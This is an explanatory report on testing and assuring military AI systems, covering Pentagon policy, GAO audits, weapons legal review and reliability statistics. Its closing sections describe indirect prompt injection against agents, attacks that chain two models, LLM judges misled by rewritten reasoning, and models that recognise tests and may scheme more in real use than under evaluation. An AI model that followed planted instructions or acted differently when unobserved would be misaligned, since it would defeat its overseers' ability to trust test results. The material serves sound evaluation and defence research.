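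Developers must show through realistic tests that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. They must also show that it will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for instructions if it can't. If the weapon's behaviour changes, for example because it has learned from new data, it needs testing again. Senior officials review each autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

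Supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden attack, which can include air defence systems like Patriot, do not need this senior review, but they must still meet the testing requirements. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review if the military need is urgent. The review does not cover software that only recommends targets to people, because such software is not an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition. Maven was reportedly used in this way before the strike on the school in Minab.

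In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy that puts speed first. It calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing and sets new deadlines for development, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The strategy also changes the meaning of "responsible AI", which the Pentagon had used for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. Responsible AI must now also use models free from any supplier's usage policy that might limit lawful military applications.

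A model's reliability is separate from whether its supplier restricts its use. A supplier can remove every restriction from a model that still misidentifies vehicles, so meeting the new condition is no evidence that a system is reliable. The older requirements still apply, and GAO still describes responsible AI as the way the Pentagon implements its 2020 principles. But project managers now have a definition that is partly about contract terms.

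### What the congressional auditors found

Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Under a 2023 memo, the division that promotes responsible AI across the department was meant to have ten staff. Only three of those posts were filled in February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the GAO report, the council that coordinates responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said collaboration would have helped with problems they had during that period. The council still had no charter, so GAO warned that it could stop meeting again. By April 2026, four years after the implementation plan, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of work were incomplete.

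GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to NPR, four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign, since a team has to look for risks to find them. Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. Still, the answers on monitoring are worrying, because a team that plans monitoring late may lack the contract terms or data to do it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) also treats monitoring as part of assurance.

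The Pentagon agreed to GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. In a separate review of how federal agencies buy AI, GAO found that four agencies, including the Pentagon, were not prepared to collect lessons learned, because their policies did not require it. Such lessons would include which contract terms and testing requirements had worked.

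### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and limit its effects.

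The duty binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol, including Britain, Russia and China. The United States signed it but never ratified it. American policy has still required legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s, and Directive 3000.09 requires them for autonomous weapons. Israel, India and Iran are also outside the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that every state should carry out reviews anyway, because no state may use a weapon that international law prohibits.

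Reviewers can judge a conventional shell largely from its design and test results, but whether an AI weapon is lawful may also depend on where it operates. A weapon that reliably tells tanks from tractors in open desert might be lawful there and indiscriminate in a farming village. Lawyers therefore need the same evidence as engineers, including the operating conditions and error rates. An approval may no longer hold once developers retrain the model. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare" and needs a legal review.

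Article 36 does not specify how to conduct a review. States do not have to publish the results, and no international body checks them. So although the treaty requires governments to assess whether a new weapon would be lawful, outsiders rarely learn how well they do it.

### Does assurance cost lives?

In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what people intend. Someone who cares about safety can also make this argument, because if AI can find roadside bombs or intercept missiles better than soldiers can, people die while it awaits approval. A fair test would compare the AI with the tired and frightened people who do the job now. An enemy that adopts AI sooner may also gain an advantage that leads to more deaths.

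Whether an army should test a system before using it depends partly on how long the tests take and how likely a hidden fault is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomb detector would save ten soldiers a year if it works, but has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden fault that would kill 50 people before anyone noticed. A year of testing would find the fault. On average, the tests would save five lives, but the delay would lead to nine deaths, so the army should skip the tests. If three months of testing would find the same fault, the delay would lead to only about two deaths, and the tests would be worthwhile. If the chance of a fault is one in four, even a full year of testing is worthwhile, because it would save more than twelve lives on average, while the delay would lead to between seven and eight deaths.

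An army that has not tested the detector does not know whether the chance of a fault is one in ten or one in four, so it needs some assurance to judge whether more would be worth the wait. The calculation also treats all deaths alike, even though delay mostly endangers a country's own soldiers and errors in targeting software often kill foreign civilians.

Supporters of assurance reply that skipping it does not save time, because soldiers will not use a system they do not trust. The Pentagon's 2022 plan presented responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) attributes slow adoption in the US military partly to uncertainty about testing and assurance. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) reports that JSP 936 has allowed teams to proceed with more confidence.

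This reply is plausible but not well supported, because these sources do not compare how quickly soldiers take up tested and untested systems. The Patriot and Detroit cases also show that people can trust unproven software far too readily. The stronger argument for assurance is that it helps people trust a system as much as they should. Without good evidence, some users will ignore a system that works and others will rely on one that does not.

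Some of the delay also has nothing to do with testing. Hegseth complained in the same speech about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". The British officers and GAO both found a shortage of qualified people, which can slow approvals without making any system safer. Hiring more would probably speed up approvals more than dropping tests would. Teams can also save time by collecting evidence while they build a system, as *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* proposes, because less work is left for the end.

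JSP 936 allows teams to limit where, when and for what purpose a system operates. The Army could therefore begin by approving the software only for the terrain its tests cover, and have analysts keep examining images of cities until it has tested the software on those too.

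## How much can testing prove about a military AI system?

A few hundred trials without a failure can show that a military AI system fails less than once in 100 uses, as long as the trials resemble real use. Tens of thousands can show that it fails less than once in 10,000. No practical amount of testing can show that a complex system fails less than once in a billion hours. Tests in one environment may also reveal little about how the system will perform in another.

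An army might have a drone with a camera and software that recognises missile launchers. When the software flags a launcher, the drone sends the picture to an operator, who decides what to do. The army could check this software in six stages, from its training data to its use in war.

### From the data to the battlefield

Engineers begin by checking that people have labelled the vehicles correctly, that the pictures cover the terrain and weather the drone will meet, and that no test picture is a near copy of a training picture. These checks find errors in the pictures the team has, but they cannot show how the software will handle a type of launcher that nobody has photographed.

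In laboratory tests, engineers run the finished software on images it has not processed before and count the false positives and false negatives. These tests are cheap and repeatable. But a high score may depend partly on the background in the images rather than the target, as Shaya's radar experiments showed, and the laboratory leaves out the vibration, dirty lenses and poor radio links of a real flight.

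Simulation tests the software in a virtual world. Engineers can thicken simulated fog step by step and measure how the error rate changes, or create situations that would be too dangerous to stage in real life. But they still don't know whether real fog would affect a real camera the same way.

Field trials use the real drone at a test range. The team knows where every vehicle is, so it can check whether each flag is correct. However, a range has only a few kinds of terrain, the same vehicles tend to be reused, and the drone is not under fire.

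In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use the drone on a realistic mission against people playing the enemy. Such a test assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its specification, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the American watchdog group POGO. Testers can measure how often operators reject a mistaken flag, which they can't measure at any earlier stage. These exercises are expensive, so there are few of them and rare errors may never appear.

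Once the drone is in service, the army can monitor how many flags its operators reject and whether the pictures start to differ from those in the tests. Missed launchers are harder to count, because no flag prompts anyone to look. Checking random unflagged pictures helps little if launchers are rare. Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows a launcher and the software misses every one. A random sample of 300 unflagged pictures would probably contain no launchers. The army would learn more by parking its own launchers where the drones patrol and counting how many the software finds.

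### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the software has handled every trial correctly. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero, because the team may have been lucky. We can work out how high p could be by calculating how likely a perfect result would be at different values of p.

The chance of success in one trial is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help to predict the result of another, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would make the perfect result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is the one for which

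(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. The exact formula gives these numbers:

| Failure rate to be shown | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days |
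| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 months |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4 years |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 410 years |

The 95% is how often the test would catch a bad system. Software that fails 1% of the time or more has at most a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular software is good enough, because that also depends on how good it was likely to be before the test.

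Good software can easily fail this test too. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, the software has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A team can allow for one failure by planning 473 trials instead, but it must choose that rule before testing starts. If it repeats the test until it gets 299 successes in a row, even poor software will eventually pass.

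The team also has to decide what counts as a trial. To limit both kinds of error to 1%, the team needs 299 launchers that the software finds and another 299 civilian vehicles that it ignores. A low error rate per vehicle can still mean frequent errors per flight. If the software wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in 10,000 and the drone passes 1,000 on each flight, about one flight in ten will produce a false flag.

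### When the trials are too alike or in the wrong place

Suppose the drone makes ten flights and takes 30 pictures on each. The team has 300 pictures, but those from a single flight share the same light, weather and vehicles. In the extreme case, the software gets all the pictures from a flight right or all of them wrong. The team then has only ten independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 26%.

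Weaker correlation also matters. Statisticians measure correlation with ρ, which runs from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. With m pictures per flight, n pictures are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent trials. If ρ is only 0.1, the 300 pictures are equivalent to about 77 trials, and the limit is about 4%. The team cannot estimate ρ from a perfect score, because there are no failures to check for clustering. The cautious choice is to count each flight as one trial.

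Unrepresentative trials can do even more damage. Suppose a drone succeeds in 299 independent trials over desert, but a fifth of its real flights will be over cities. The trials support a failure rate below 1% in the desert and no claim about cities. If the software always failed over cities, its overall failure rate could be as high as 21%. A million more desert trials would only bring that limit down to 20%. Such failure is plausible, given how badly Shaya's network did on unfamiliar scenes.

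### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Some equipment must almost never fail. For example, civil aviation rules often require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out how much a period without failures reveals about the future. They assumed that the failure rate is constant and that the observer starts with no opinion about it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running for another t hours without one is

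t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. So after 1,000 hours without failure, there is only an even chance of another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Testing many copies of a system at once does not shorten the test enough to make very high reliability practical to demonstrate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear with one copy being tested, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

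Fixing faults during testing also brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini examined data from a command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the team has to rebuild its confidence in the system.

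A developer's good record adds only modest confidence. If a method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, one estimate of the chance that it will succeed on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next project falls short. Strong grounds for confidence before testing can make up for a short test, but most of the confidence then comes from those grounds.

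Measurement can still be useful despite these arguments. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Dstl, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied setting a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do. Butler and Finelli's calculations include an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test ten inputs a second, about 16 months of testing could be enough even for their one-in-a-billion target. They add that checking whether each answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

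Target-recognition software has usually been far from these extremes. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) compared typical image classifiers with the strictest level in industrial safety standards, which allows one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. The classifiers made an error once in every 10 to 1,000 images. A few hundred well-chosen trials can expose an error rate of 5%. The limits on testing matter most for rare and terrible errors, such as mistaking a school for a military base.

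### Choosing the conditions to test

Many things affect what the drone's camera records, including terrain, season, height, sunlight and camouflage. With eight such factors and four values for each, there are 65,536 combinations. At 20 trials a day, testing each combination once would take about nine years.

As a shortcut, a few dozen trials can cover every pair of conditions, such as snow with a low sun, at least once. These trials are good at exposing faults, but they don't give a failure rate because they don't reflect how often each combination occurs in use. Testers can estimate that rate from random trials drawn in proportion to expected use, though these may include hardly any examples of rare conditions.

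The team can combine these methods by first using the pairs to find and fix faults, then running fresh random trials separately for each kind of terrain. Showing a rate below 1% on each of five terrains takes 1,495 trials instead of 299, but if the war moves from the desert to a city, the army can recalculate the overall limit from results it already has. This works only for terrain the team has tested, because, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

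*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* acknowledges that a team sometimes needs more data than it can feasibly collect. An army may then have to limit how it uses a drone instead.

### Testing against deliberate deception

The 3/n rule assumes that difficult conditions turn up by chance, but an enemy can choose them. Suppose one paint pattern in 100,000 makes the software miss a launcher. Random tests would probably never include it, but an enemy who discovers it can paint it on every launcher. The miss rate would then rise from almost zero to 100% without any change to the software.

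The army therefore also needs a red team. It might start with cheap physical tricks such as nets, tyres and dummy launchers, then try adversarial patches, patterns designed to make a model misread an image. Useful measurements include how often a trick works, whether it still works from other heights and angles, and how much money and inside knowledge of the system it took. After the developers add defences, the red team should try again, since a defence against one pattern may not stop a slightly different one.

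If a red team finds no weakness in a military AI system, the army learns only that testers with that much skill, time and access did not find one. The test report should therefore state all three along with the result. Splitting the testing between groups can also leave gaps. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* describes how security testers may look only for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both groups can then approve the robot without anyone testing whether a doctored image could cause a dangerous manoeuvre.

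### When can a simulator replace real trials?

Computers can now run enormous numbers of simulated trials. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that this had eased the problem of long tests, but argued that other doubts then matter more. The simulator may be wrong, and so may the "oracle", the program that decides whether each answer is correct. If the oracle makes the same mistake as the software, the test counts the wrong answer as a success.

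Suppose the software completes three million simulated trials without failing. In the simulated world, its failure rate is below about one in a million. But suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance that the simulator leaves out something that would make the software fail 10% of the time. The expected failure rate in the real world is then at least 0.5%, and more simulated trials cannot reduce it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that such doubt is hard to escape because people can rarely be certain that a claim about reliability is true.

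A good way to test a simulator is to use it to predict real flights. The team simulates a set of planned flights, records the errors it expects, then flies the drone and compares the actual errors with the predicted ones. It should compare individual errors as well as totals, because a simulator can predict the right number of errors but the wrong causes, such as fog instead of glare. Realistic images are not enough, since the drone's software may rely on details that people do not notice. Accurate predictions for flights over desert also give little reason to trust the simulator's predictions for flights over a city.

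Simulation therefore works best alongside real trials. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier and test in repeated rounds, using "digital twins", or virtual copies of a system. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. In a separate review, GAO urged the US Navy to plan its investment in digital testing and decide whether to keep the capability its self-defence test ship provides.

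### Limiting the harm from a mistake

If testing cannot rule out a mistake, designers can make it less harmful. Adler and Klaes describe an order of preference from machine safety, in which designers remove the hazard if possible, then add protection, and rely on warnings only for what remains. Removing the hazard could mean leaving weapons off the drone, so that it cannot fire on a false flag. A monitor could add protection by withholding a flag when a picture looks too unlike the training data, or until the software has recognised the launcher from several angles. Designers might also warn operators that the software is unreliable over cities.

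Designers also need a fallback mode for when a monitor intervenes. A drone, for example, could send the operator the picture without a label, or fly home. The fallback needs testing too, because a shutdown at the wrong moment can be dangerous, such as when a drone cuts its engine over a crowd.

Adding a second recognition program may improve reliability less than expected. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If each program misses 1% of launchers and their errors are independent, both will miss the same launcher only once in 10,000 times, and a few hundred trials of each program might be enough to support that figure, instead of 29,956. But if fog defeats both, the combined miss rate could stay close to 1%. The team has to test the programs together to measure that rate.

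Good design can also reduce what the tests have to prove. An error rate of 1% may be acceptable if a false alarm wastes ten seconds of an operator's time, and 299 trials can support that rate. If a false alarm launches a missile, the army may need an error rate too low to demonstrate by testing.

### Recording the reasons a claim might be false

An assurance case brings this evidence together. For the drone, one claim might be that in daylight, over desert and farmland, the software wrongly flags fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles. Engineers call a reason that such a claim might be false a "defeater". A short list could look like this:

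| Defeater | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The 299 test vehicles appeared on only 12 flights | Make more flights and count each as one trial | Open |
| The software has learned the test range's terrain | Hide the background, then repeat the test elsewhere | Mitigated if the error rate stays below 1% |
| Farm machinery looks different at harvest | Do not use the software in those months | Mitigated by a limit on use |
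| Drivers may alter their vehicles in unexpected ways | Monitor rejected flags and retest if they increase | Some risk remains |

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and proposes a standard record for each defeater. The card identifies the claim it threatens, who raised the problem and why it matters. It also describes when and where the problem occurs, how the team has responded and what risk remains.

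The worked example is a small drone that has to avoid other aircraft, using radar, a camera and signals from the aircraft themselves. The safety argument depended on the sensors backing each other up. But in glare or partial cloud their readings conflicted, and the drone switched back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. When the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their errors. The card gives a frequency of 15% across 100 test missions. The proposed fix keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but some drones cannot use it, so the defeater remains open.

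An open defeater does not have to stop a project, but whoever approves the drone should know about it. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team answers many trivial objections and leaves out the serious ones. They also found defeaters so vague that they amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". An outside reviewer could help with both problems. The cards still need a trial, because the researchers demonstrated them on two examples but did not test whether reviewers who use them find more faults.

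Combining evidence strengthens a claim, but often by less than people expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a good development record and a long failure-free test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. A safety case can also go out of date without the army knowing, because an outside supplier may update a model without notice (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*).

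### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

In the United States, the armed services run most operational tests, while an independent office oversees them and checks whether they are good enough. Congress created the office, called the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 after scandals over weapons that worked badly. It reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended its contractor support, though the office could ask for some back after 60 days. Before the cut, the office had 126 civilian posts, about 20 of them vacant, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog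 warns* (2026). GAO's breakdown starts from a lower total of 89 posts and shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026.

Hegseth argued that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that this work slowed weapons delivery. According to the memo, the changes would save more than $300 million a year. In a video quoted by DefenseScoop, he said the aim was "that warfighters get what they need faster". This argument has some force, because a second layer of review takes time and may repeat the work of the services' own testers. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

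But GAO concluded that the cut had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told GAO they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. The office had gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, the use of radio and radar signals to jam or deceive, where an inexperienced reviewer could easily overlook a weak test. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

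The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, so the fall does not directly measure lost scrutiny. More worryingly, the auditors also found that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster route to service, as Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. GAO identified a risk but did not confirm any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops, and its findings do not separate AI systems from other weapons.

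Critics also question the motive for the cut. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cited unnamed sources who said it was partly triggered by the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield. In August 2026 two Democratic members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, asked Hegseth to reverse the cut. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), they noted that Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties.

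By the end of July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge either side's case. POGO (2026) has put copies online. The letter also says that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had given no justification for the reorganisation. Publishing the internal review would at least show which work Hegseth considered redundant and whether anyone else was doing it.

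## Why are language-model agents harder to assure?

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI tools that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Officials promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such tools. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, including Agent Network, and had made no statement about their status by mid-August.

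Agent Network uses language-model agents, systems in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. Software that recognises missile launchers takes in a picture and returns a label. By contrast, an agent that prepares options might search a database, read a report, query a sensor, save a note and draft a plan, with each step depending on earlier results. Testers have to judge this whole sequence, which they call a trajectory, as well as the final answer, because an agent can reach a good answer by an unacceptable route.

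Small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent and it never corrects them. Its chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Real agents correct some mistakes and build on others, so the true figure could be higher or lower, and testers have to measure it over whole runs. Estimating reliability from failure-free trials also assumes that the system stays the same between trials, but an agent that retains information from earlier runs may behave differently in later ones.

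### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

Richard and colleagues examined whether established test methods work for agents in command and control, the work of directing military forces. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices, such as metrics, protocols and required procedures. They found that these practices rely on eight assumptions about the system under test, which fall into four groups. These are specifiability (testers can describe the system in advance), stability (the description stays true), composability (tests of the parts are a guide to the whole) and supervisability (a person can keep control).

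| Group | What existing tests assume | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent puts together new sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses its own sources during the run |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and databases are fixed before deployment | The set can grow after approval |
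| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from the same process | Early differences affect later steps, and memory links one run to the next |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new software version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities |
| Composability | Parts behave in combination much as they did alone | Each agent works from text that another agent has just written |
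| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | Agents are opaque, work fast and delegate tasks |

Testers normally sort situations into classes and try an example from each. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both belong to the class "unit reassignment", so a tester might check only the harmless one and approve the whole class.

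An agent that chooses its own sources is also easier to deceive, because a language model may treat text in a document as an instruction. An enemy could plant such text in a report the agent is likely to read, an attack called indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of these attacks in automated tests, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but an enemy can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, about 330 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success.

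Richard and colleagues conclude that agents mainly weaken the argument in an assurance case, because accurate test results may no longer show how the system will behave in the field.

The paper's conclusion is based on documents and interviews with about a dozen experts, chosen through personal contacts. The researchers did not test any agents. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and the published record leaves out much of what experienced testers do informally. The paper therefore identifies gaps in published methods but does not show that Agent Network or any other system is unsafe. Its command scenarios are illustrations, and real systems may work differently.

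### Keeping track of ships

In one scenario, an agent maintains a shared map of the ships, submarines and aircraft around a naval task group. It works in a cycle:

1. The agent looks for gaps in the map and chooses which source to query, such as a radar, a surveillance aircraft, an underwater sensor or an allied report.
2. It updates the map with the answers and with its own inferences.
3. When the watch changes, the next officer inherits a map that does not separate what the sensors detected from what the agent inferred.
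4. The agent keeps its inferences in memory, where they influence what it does next.

Because the agent chooses its sources, it can make a simple experiment hard to interpret. Suppose testers switch off a radar to measure how much worse the map gets, and the agent turns to allied reports instead. If the map gets worse, the testers cannot easily tell whether the missing radar or the poor reports caused it. The agent also decides what counts as a gap, so a map can look complete because the agent never looked in the right place.

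An agent's memory can preserve a mistake. Suppose the agent wrongly infers that a distant warship is a fishing boat and records it as one. It may not check again, and the officer cannot tell that the label was a guess. The software version has not changed, so nothing prompts a new test. The navy could freeze the memory to keep the agent as it was when tested, but then the agent could not carry the map from one watch to the next, which is the purpose of the memory.

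Testers can partly solve this by recording the source and time of every item in memory. They can then change one item, run the agent again and see whether its behaviour changes. Richard and colleagues found that developers rarely record this information and cannot easily reconstruct it afterwards.

### Fitting three plans together

In another scenario, a commander gives a planning agent a campaign objective. The agent passes subtasks to three other agents, which plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. It merges their plans into a set of options, which it updates as the enemy moves or the weather changes.

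The three agents might each pass when tested alone and still produce a faulty combined plan. Suppose the supply plan assumes that a brigade will reach a river on Thursday, while the strike plan assumes Tuesday. Each plan is sound by itself, but together they leave the brigade fighting for two days without fresh ammunition. Human planners might have noticed the mismatch while talking to one another, but the agents have replaced those conversations.

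Testing the whole system is hard because its output varies from run to run. Two headquarters could enter the same objective and get different plans without either making a mistake, so one good plan is weak evidence that the next will be good. Testers have to run the system many times and measure how much the results vary. This variation can also hide the effect they are looking for. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

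A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. In one experiment, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it shows why testers should attack models in combination.

Changing priorities also make an agent's errors harder to detect. The planning agent might correctly divert fuel to another unit because of new intelligence, or mistakenly divert it because it has misread the commander's intent. The order looks the same in both cases, and testers have no standard way to tell them apart.

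### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues find that published methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this command system is reliable". They propose ten narrower claims that better methods might support:

- Specifiability: the agent has a limited role in a stated context. Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable. Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen.
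- Stability: testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation. They can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was justified. Corrections reach every decision that depends on the wrong information, and arrive in time.
- Composability: testers have measured how the combined system differs from its parts, and can attribute the differences to design choices. They can observe and test the messages between agents. They can trace a failure to its origin and know how errors spread. They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the combination.

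Several of these claims require checking long trajectories, which is slow, so developers often use another language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certifying a system. In one study they cite, rewriting an agent's reasoning without changing its actions increased the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

None of the ten claims covers supervisability. The paper explains why agents are difficult to supervise but does not assess methods for showing that supervision works. That would require experiments with human operators and a stable measure of the agent's performance, since nobody can tell whether an operator trusts an agent too much without knowing how reliable the agent is. This gap matters for Agent Network because the Pentagon relies on commanders to make every targeting decision. A commander's presence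 is not evidence of effective control, and human approval has well-known limits.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

Test results are a guide to real use only if the system behaves similarly in both. Language models can often recognise a test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. It scored each model by how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model in each commercial family scored highest.

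That study measured what models can do when asked. Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test without being prompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research that found such signs in about 26% of problems from a standard coding test, but in under 1% of the real conversations examined.

Counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning is easier but less reliable. According to Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of the tests, or its awareness might be harder to see.

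Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models on hazardous tasks with simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. But the study found no systematic effect of awareness on outcomes, and the suspicious episodes may have differed in other ways. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models acted covertly, and another, on open models, that found small effects at most. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless testers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

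Even so, a modest difference can invalidate a safety claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the safety claim allows up to 10% in use. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the model passes the test but exceeds the claim's 10% limit in use. More tests of the same kind would estimate the 5% test rate more precisely but would not reveal the 25% rate in use.

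To estimate the differential, testers need to observe the model on similar tasks in conditions like those of real use. A navy could compare its agent's tracking of ships in exercises with its tracking on routine patrols, but it may not be able to make such a comparison for the opening hours of a war.

### What Anthropic's test incidents mean for evidence

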